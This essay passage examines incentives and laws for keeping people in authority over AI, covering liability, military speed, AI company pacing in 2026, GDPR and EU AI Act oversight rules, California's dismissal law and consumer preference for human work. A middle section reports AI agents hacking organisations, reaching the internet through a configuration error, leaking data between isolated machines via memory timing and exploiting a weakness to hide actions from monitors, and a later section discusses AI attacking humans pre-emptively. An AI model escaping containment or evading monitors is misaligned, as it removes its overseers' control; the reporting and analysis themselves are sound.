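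### Who pays for the mistakes

A company's incentive to drop its checks also depends on how much of the damage from its accidents it pays for. Suppose human checks cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. They prevent $1.5 million of damage in an average year, so a company that pays for all the damage will keep them. If it pays for only a third, the checks save it $500,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so it does better without them.

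Companies that develop self-driving cars pay for much of the damage their cars cause. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced the data to improve the software again. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Hurrying was expensive for Cruise, then one of the leading companies. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the following year its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis, while its rival Waymo kept expanding.

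Caution was not a competitive disadvantage there. People decided where the cars could go and when they were ready, but the cars still replaced drivers.

Competition can weaken safety even in aviation, where airlines have learned a good deal about keeping pilots able to take over from automatic systems and everybody notices a crash. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing eventually paid heavily, but when it made its decisions it was facing an immediate loss of sales to Airbus, and the crashes were only a possibility. Liability gives a company less reason to be careful when the accident may happen under the next chief executive.

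Social media companies had even less reason to be careful, because the harms they cause are hard to trace. A network that paid people to check what its algorithm promoted would have borne all the cost and received little of the benefit.

Financial markets offer a way around the problem. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention it because automated trading probably played a part and because it led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. No trading firm wants to be the only one that stops to think for five minutes, but if the exchange stops all of them at once, none loses ground to the others.

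### Minutes and seconds

In war, an enemy will not agree to a pause like a halt in stock trading. A Straits Times column on human oversight describes AI systems that cut the time needed to find and attack a target from hours to minutes or even seconds, while formally leaving the final decision to a person.

Suppose such a system proposes a target every ten seconds, and an officer needs ten minutes to check one properly. Sixty officers could check every target, but each attack would still start ten minutes late. More officers would not shorten the delay, and if the target is a missile that will land in three minutes, no number of officers could check it in time. An army that required officers to approve each shot would lose to one that did not.

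In missile defence, people can still keep some authority by deciding beforehand what the system may fire at, and where. Many other military decisions are much less urgent. A strike on a building can usually wait ten minutes, and a government choosing whether to enter a war often has days. Speed is therefore a strong argument only for automating the urgent decisions, though an army that has bought a fast system may find it hard to use it slowly, even when there is time.

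Customers, as well as enemies, can penalise those who keep people in charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic set two limits on military use of Claude: no mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and no integration into fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 these limits led to a dispute over its contract with the Pentagon. *AI 156 Part 1 They Do Mean the Effect on Jobs* says the Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and also to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", on the level of the Chinese company Huawei. It calls losing the contract no big deal. The label was a more serious threat, because it could have driven away other customers who did business with the Pentagon. A developer in this position can lose business for keeping people in charge even if its product is the best available.

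### The AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies resemble Greenblatt's two teams more closely than most organisations do. There are only a few of them, one rarely leads the others by much, and many of their leaders think it matters a great deal who is ahead.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, much as a pessimist would have predicted, it changed the policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in a joint statement that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers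 urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not agree on much beyond this. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

By then AI agents had begun to escape from their tests. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In response, OpenAI paused some training of its strongest models for two weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It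 resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Between those dates, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the episode among the year's incidents.

So companies in a close race can stop for weeks and survive. But each of these pauses followed an incident that had alarmed the public, when a company might lose more by carrying on than by stopping. The two leaders also paused at around the same time, so neither can have gained much on the other. The pauses were also short, and Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the halted model.

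International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* similarly notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched products in the first days of October, within weeks of their leaders endorsing a slower pace. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, at least for Anthropic, whose new model was cheap. A company can sell cheaper versions of its existing models while slowing work on the next generation.

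Some of the burdens outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now gives its frontier models stored copies of web pages during training instead of access to the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. It also monitors the models more closely, which it estimates takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

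That figure helps with the disagreement about whether the burden of monitoring is one-off or permanent. If a company's computing power doubles every year and monitoring means it needs 20 per cent more for the same result, it stays about three months behind a rival that monitors nothing, rather than falling further behind each year. A company can keep using extra computing for monitoring indefinitely and be no worse off than after a single delay, provided the extra amount doesn't grow faster than the company does.

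The work of checking AI agents might grow faster. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences, they found previously unknown software flaws, and some passed information between isolated machines by exploiting tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. Separately, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. If every new generation of models can find holes that the last one could not, Greenblatt's opponent is right that the checking never ends. But OpenAI's test suggests that better models may also make checking cheaper, since AI agents did much of the searching.

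### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

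This is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses. If Amodei is right about how close the companies are, it also seems to go further than Anthropic's February policy required. In Greenblatt's model, giving up six weeks would reduce a company's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, before allowing for whether the safety work succeeded. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the delay. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than a hundred other employees are following them.

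Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for eleven days, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show how much of the rise was due to the delay, but a large cost from keeping people in charge should have pushed the price down. Perhaps investors thought that a serious accident would hurt the company more than the delay, or that the essay made regulation more likely and that regulation would suit Anthropic. They may also have just been excited about a new share.

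All of this restraint was meant to stop AI systems from escaping or turning against their developers, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a company will pay to keep people making its decisions. Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in the same month that Amodei first called for a slower pace. A company can spend heavily on containing its AI while its staff leave more and more decisions to it.

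### Slowing down together

Amodei made that first call on 12 September, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". In 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, he had seen little sense in slowing down. He now argued that another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

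By Greenblatt's numbers, a joint delay is much better than a lone one. If both companies spend a month on safety, neither loses ground, and whichever wins has an even chance of having done the work successfully, so people stay in control in half of all cases. If only B does the work, people stay in control in a sixth of cases. But each company would gain from secretly breaking an agreement to delay, so each has to be able to check on the other.

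Amodei proposes that outside evaluators do the checking from inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. METR's investigation of Anthropic was an early version of this, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise might want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Checking is harder across borders. Anthropic holds that a credible slowdown would need an international agreement whose members could verify one another's compliance. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the employees' statement, says such an agreement would have to settle what triggers a slowdown, who certifies compliance, and when the limits end. It adds that governments may struggle to monitor the equipment developers use to train their models. American companies could slow down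 for a while without China, since a six-month lead would cover about four delays like Anthropic's, but they could not do so indefinitely.

Having few competitors also helps, as Davidson argued, and the heads of the leading companies agreed with one another remarkably quickly in September. Duvenaud is less sure that AI advice would help them keep such an agreement, because problems of this kind might get harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

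Competition law is an obstacle for now, because it forbids rivals to restrict output together, and an agreement among AI companies to develop their products more slowly can look very much like that. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such agreements, warns that existing exemptions offer only partial protection and that Congress may need to create a new one. Some critics have already called the September understanding a cartel. In his November essay, Amodei argued that voluntary steps were not enough and that only legislation could make every company comply. By then, Donald Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

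## Laws and institutions that reserve roles for people

Amodei wanted legislation to slow AI down, but most existing laws about human control have the narrower aim of reserving certain decisions, professions or kinds of property for people. A legislature can easily give someone formal authority over a decision, but it is harder to ensure that they have the time, information and skill to use it.

### The right to a human decision

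Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A typical case is a bank whose software refuses mortgages by itself. The article has applied since May 2018 and binds companies and public bodies that handle personal data.

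The right does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, a machine makes the first decision, but the person can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals in an eight-hour day spends about a minute and a half on each, and her employer can claim that a person decided all of them. Courts have begun to close the gap by looking at who really decided. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud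 with little more than symbolic human involvement. But the drivers had to sue, and winning took more than two years.

Britain has since put a similar test into its own version of the law. Under *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is a better definition of human involvement, but Britain also relaxed the ban on such decisions. Organisations may now automate most important decisions if they let people contest them, and stricter limits apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records.

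The EU may loosen its rule too. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the European Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. An early compromise text among the member states dropped that change, according to the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026), but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Article 22 applies as before until the talks finish.

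### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer to protecting effective authority. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

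These powers let people refuse or reverse a decision, but not determine which options they see. A recruiter can reject everyone on an AI's shortlist and still never see the candidates it left out. The law also doesn't require a person to approve each output, except when a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can drop this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to someone losing their liberty.

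*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. One possible test is to mix known errors in with real cases. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A test for someone reviewing an AI's answers would also have to include correct answers, to show how often the reviewer reversed them.

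Nobody knows how well Article 14 works, because it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

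Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, provided its design didn't change significantly in that time. The same regulation weakened firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding, which is poor preparation for duties that depend on capable overseers.

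### California's rule on dismissals

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He objected that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. A narrower bill, sponsored by the state's union federation, passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to the California State Senate. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

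The text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) applies to private employers and most public ones. If an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody, a person must corroborate the system's output. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a notice saying that the employer relied on such a system and whom to contact. In a legal dispute, an employer shown to have used such a system must prove that it followed the rules.

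This requires more than a signature, but the person may corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer whose scanner was faulty for a week. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find that it confirms how slow he was. His supervisor may know about the fault, but the law only allows the reviewer to ask her and does not require it.

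The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240, so an employer that cared only about the penalty would skip the review whenever the chance of having to pay was below 48 per cent. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping the review riskier, but legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue on their own behalf. They also limited the bill to employees, which probably excludes many drivers who work through apps, like those who won in Amsterdam. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides other protection.

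The law does not stop employers from replacing people with AI. A manager who reads the figures carefully and agrees that software is cheaper can lawfully dismiss the whole department. The law also does not cover hiring, where Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that most of the decline for young workers occurred.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. The results are discouraging. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have used such tools, or they may have decided that a recruiter's involvement put their tools outside the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

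### Licensed professions and company boards

Professional licensing, which predates concern about AI, reserves whole occupations for people. In most countries only a licensed doctor may practise medicine, and only a qualified lawyer may do certain legal work for others. Regulators can remove a licence, so its holder has a personal reason to be careful.

Some American states have recently extended this protection. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. California health insurers cannot use AI alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, because a licensed professional must make that decision. Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

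A licence can also reserve responsibility for people while AI does most of the work. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. Their effective authority depends on how much of that output they check, and they could check less of it as the firm takes on more cases, even if the licence stays the same.

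Company law has a similar limitation. Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. People must therefore still approve the proposals a company's AI makes to its board, but the rule doesn't require the directors to understand what they approve.

Licensing could do more than this because it also controls training. A medical regulator could require doctors to show every few years that they can still read a scan without AI. This would help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, and it would also keep the profession able to take the work back.

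### Who takes the blame

Where no special rule applies, ordinary liability law influences whether organisations keep people in charge. A company that has to pay for an AI's mistakes may employ people to catch them, and may also employ someone who can be blamed for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times quotes her as writing that a person in an automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

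In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. American safety investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

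She was partly to blame, because she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and it had done little to check that she stayed alert. The investigators criticised both. A fairer rule would hold overseers responsible for errors they had the time, information and power to prevent, and hold the company responsible for the rest. Under that rule, the bank that gives its clerk a minute and a half for each mortgage would be liable for most of the clerk's mistakes.

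Fear of blame can also lead professionals to defer to AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to find against him if an AI had spotted it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when he thinks the AI is wrong. He still signs the report, but the prospect of a lawsuit has reduced his control over its contents.

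Other rules put liability on companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. These rules leave companies to decide whether human checks are worth the money, and don't give any particular person authority.

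### Whether AI can own property

If the law treated AI systems as persons, they could own things and be sued themselves. Idaho ruled this out in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids state bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. American courts had shown no sign of recognising AI as a person, so these laws are mostly precautions. A 2025 Ohio bill proposed to state explicitly that AI could not own property or serve as a company director.

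Such laws support the view that people could lose their work but keep control as owners. If an AI system cannot hold money, whatever it earns legally belongs to a person or an organisation. But an AI system could control that organisation. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law may allow someone to set up a company, put software in charge under its operating agreement, and then leave it without any members. Even if courts rejected this, a company with an inattentive human owner could give AI nearly as much freedom.

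Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI no rights could be dangerous. They imagine very capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People might switch such a system off at any time, so it has a reason to disable them first, and people who understand this have a reason to act even sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace between people and AI systems is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could profit from trade. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace, peace is worth 5 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack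 still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

One argument is that giving AI systems a right not to be harmed would not be enough by itself, because they would have little reason to believe people would respect it. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep their promises.

This is a good reason to doubt that fewer rights for AI always make people safer. But the argument applies to AI with its own goals, and only while people have something to sell. If people's work became worth no more than the computing power it saved, as in Restrepo's model, AI systems might gain little from trading with them. AI systems that could own property might also gradually acquire most of it. Davidson expects competition between copies to keep them poor, but Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if they earn enough to make peace worth keeping.

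### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. He said it would take over public procurement and make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website.

Parliament can question a human minister, a prime minister can dismiss her, and a court can imprison her. Diella can answer questions, but dismissal or prison would mean nothing to it. The president's decree addressed this by making Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. Rama is therefore the one legally accountable, and Diella's title does not make him any more so, though it may confuse people about whom to blame.

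The title is also very little guide to Diella's actual authority. Diella is only a tool if officials write the criteria for a tender and can overrule the result. If it chooses the winners and nobody can check its reasons, it has more power than many human ministers, and Rama could be blamed for decisions he hadn't understood. The people who set its criteria could still take bribes even though software can't, so a losing bidder would need to know who they were.

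### Taxing work and taxing AI

Taxes affect whether employers use people or machines, though they don't reserve any jobs. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of roughly 25 to 34 per cent, and software and equipment at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. If the worker is taxed at 25 per cent and the machine at 5 per cent, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so a firm buys the machine even though it uses up more resources. If both rates were 15 per cent, the firm would keep the worker. But if very capable AI could do the job for $10, no plausible change in tax rates would keep the worker in the job. Equal taxation removes an artificial reason to replace people,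 and it matters most while AI costs about as much as they do.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose a tax on AI use. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. A 10 per cent tax would add ten cents to each dollar a customer spends on AI. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. This partly answers the worry that AI profits will support only the citizens of the countries that own the companies.

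The token tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. So if an insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI, it would presumably pay no token tax on that AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is supposed to remove the incentive to choose AI over human workers. In this form it would do little to reduce that incentive, though it could still raise money for people who had lost their jobs.

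A tax on the tokens that AI companies process would also be difficult to collect. Companies could under-report their tokens, so cloud providers would keep independent counts. If those were unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount based on each model's average use, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the model. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that the first two methods still have unsolved problems, so a tax today would have to rely on audits, the most intrusive method. A company that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the count. They suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

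A tax on computing operations would be easier to audit, but it would raise less money as models became more efficient. A developer that halved the computing needed to write a web page would also halve its tax, even though the AI replaced just as much human work. Small countries may also struggle to impose either tax. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, so the paper recommends that countries act as a group. The token tax is still a proposal.

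### Steering AI towards augmentation

Some economists would rather change which AI systems companies build. Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers and businesses put too much effort into imitating people. AI that imitates workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power. He calls this a trap because those workers then find it harder to win the political changes that would redirect the technology. AI that lets people do new things would leave them with more power. He adds that imitation also limits progress, since automating every task in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks more leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

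In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson suggest that governments could steer AI by taxing labour and equipment more equally, funding research into tools that complement people, and creating a body of AI experts inside government. The experts could advise public schools and health services on which tools were worth buying, and their advice could be influential because governments pay for a large part of both sectors. A hospital might choose software that helps a nurse handle cases that now go to a doctor, which would spread expertise among more people.

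However, officials might not be able to tell in advance whether a tool will augment workers or displace them. Software that writes a surveyor's reports could do either, depending on how many more valuations clients order. Officials could use Brynjolfsson's data on how people used Claude to distinguish the two afterwards, but this would be more useful for adjusting a subsidy than for deciding what to fund first.

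Steering may also work only for a while. Chess programs now play better alone than with human help. If the same happens in medicine, a tool built to help nurses will eventually do better without them, and the hospital will need some other reason to keep them in charge.

### What reserved roles cost

Rules that keep people in charge can make decisions worse once an AI system is good enough, and the law may not change as the system improves. If an AI diagnosed a disease better alone than with a doctor, a law requiring that the doctor be able to overrule it would harm some patients.

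Laws that reserve roles for people can also protect professionals more than the public. A ban on legal advice from AI benefits every lawyer, including those whose advice is worse than the AI's, and harms people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Many of them would have no one to advise them if AI could not. The same concern applies less strongly to medicine, where a bad machine can do harm that is harder to undo.

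In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the overseeing expected of them. The policies may also do harm, because a government can adopt a faulty system more easily if it can point to a person supposedly checking it. Green would require an agency to show, before using a system, that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. This is more demanding than naming an overseer, but it would keep people in the process only where they were useful. Someone who thinks people should decide whom to imprison, even if they decide less accurately, would need a rule that didn't depend on evidence that oversight works.

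How much a country loses to less regulated rivals depends on what the rule applies to. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about people in the EU even when a foreign company makes them, so an American lender gains no advantage over a French one in the French market. But a French manufacturer that has to keep people in its factory offices would fall behind foreign rivals in markets abroad if employing those people cost more than it saved by preventing mistakes.

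Legislators have mostly avoided this problem in defence and national security, where the competition is fiercest. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on dismissals exempts employers that need an automated system to fulfil a federal defence contract. If countries fear losing a war more than losing a market, they will find it hardest to reserve decisions for people in these areas, where a wrong decision could also kill the most people.

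## Whether people will want people in these roles

Laws that reserve roles for people last only while voters want to keep them, and customers can keep a person in a job without any law. A hotel whose guests like talking to a receptionist has a reason to employ one even if a screen could check them in faster. If people generally want human providers and decision-makers, an organisation may lose very little by keeping people in charge, but it has one less reason to do so if they don't care.

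### What people say they would pay for

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey on creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for something a person had made than for something AI had generated, though the survey did not require them to pay anything.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers would pay more for a story they believed a human had written. They gave 654 Americans the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest believed Brown had. All were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about 18 cents. More than a third of all participants said they would pay more for a human author,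 but even these participants offered no more when they believed Brown had written the story. However, everyone had already read half the story before making an offer. The label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop, particularly if her friends will see what she buys.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had people compete directly with AI in a larger experiment. Participants tried to improve very plain computer games by giving three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. A language model gave the same agent a single set of instructions, without testing the result. Buyers said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play an improved game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The AI also beat 180 people who worked in creative industries,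 and buyers rated its games as more creative than theirs.

Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Human designers also did no better when buyers knew the money would go to them. This is good evidence against a strong preference for human design in cheap entertainment. It is weaker evidence about things people make by hand, because an AI agent wrote the code for the human-designed games too.

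*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, offers evidence for the other side. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, some described as human-made and some as involving AI. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI one, apparently because people felt that AI could always make another. This may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for human-made games, since anyone can copy a computer game.

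Like the economists who replied to Restrepo, Imas expects people to spend more on human services as they get richer, and he thinks the wish for status will add to this. He points to Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas per shop after deciding that automation had gone too far. He also notes that rich households already spend a larger share of their money on such services. One reader of Imas's essay doubted that the spending of today's rich shows what a much richer society would buy. Someone studying a medieval lord with forty times the average income would have learned little about how an American on $40,000 a year spends money now. The lord might have paid people to wash his clothes, which the American can do with a washing machine.

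### When nobody can tell

A preference for human work affects what people buy only if they know which work is human. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones people had made. The median reader got 60 per cent right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people who took the test. Readers thought their favourite picture was human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other readers thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6 per cent of the time.

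People may enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may assume that a picture so good must have a human maker. The data don't show which. Disliking AI art did little to stop readers from preferring it. Among those most hostile to it, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the keenest, between a third and two fifths of readers chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

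A dishonest seller can therefore profit from people's preference for human art by passing off AI art as human-made. According to Columbia Business School, honest artists may be able to keep their prices by clearly separating their work from AI's. Buyers would need some way to check that a person made the work. Artists who use AI for only part of a picture also have a reason not to disclose it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down work with an AI label even when the AI had only assisted a person.

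### Being judged by a machine

People might care more about having a human decide their case than about having a human design the games they play. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered business students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up if a doctor would do it and 26 per cent if a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. They concluded that patients worry a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. The students had never used a modern chatbot, so the gap may be smaller now.

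In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans considered a human judge fairer than an AI one, other things being equal. But much of what they valued was the chance to speak and a decision they could understand. An AI judge that offered both could seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This suggests that people object partly to how they expect an AI judge to treat them, and developers can change how it treats them.

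The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, which professional recruiters had not expected. According to Chicago Booth, about 80 per cent of those given a choice chose the AI, perhaps because they thought it fairer or because it was available at any hour. Applicants nonetheless rated the AI significantly less natural, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. All the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and a candidate for a senior post might expect more attention.

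The AI asked the questions, but recruiters still decided whom to hire, which may have mattered to applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which people thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. If applicants mainly want to know that a person has looked at their file, a manager with as little time as the bank's mortgage clerk may satisfy them without ever changing a decision. Demand for human deciders would then do little to protect people's effective authority.

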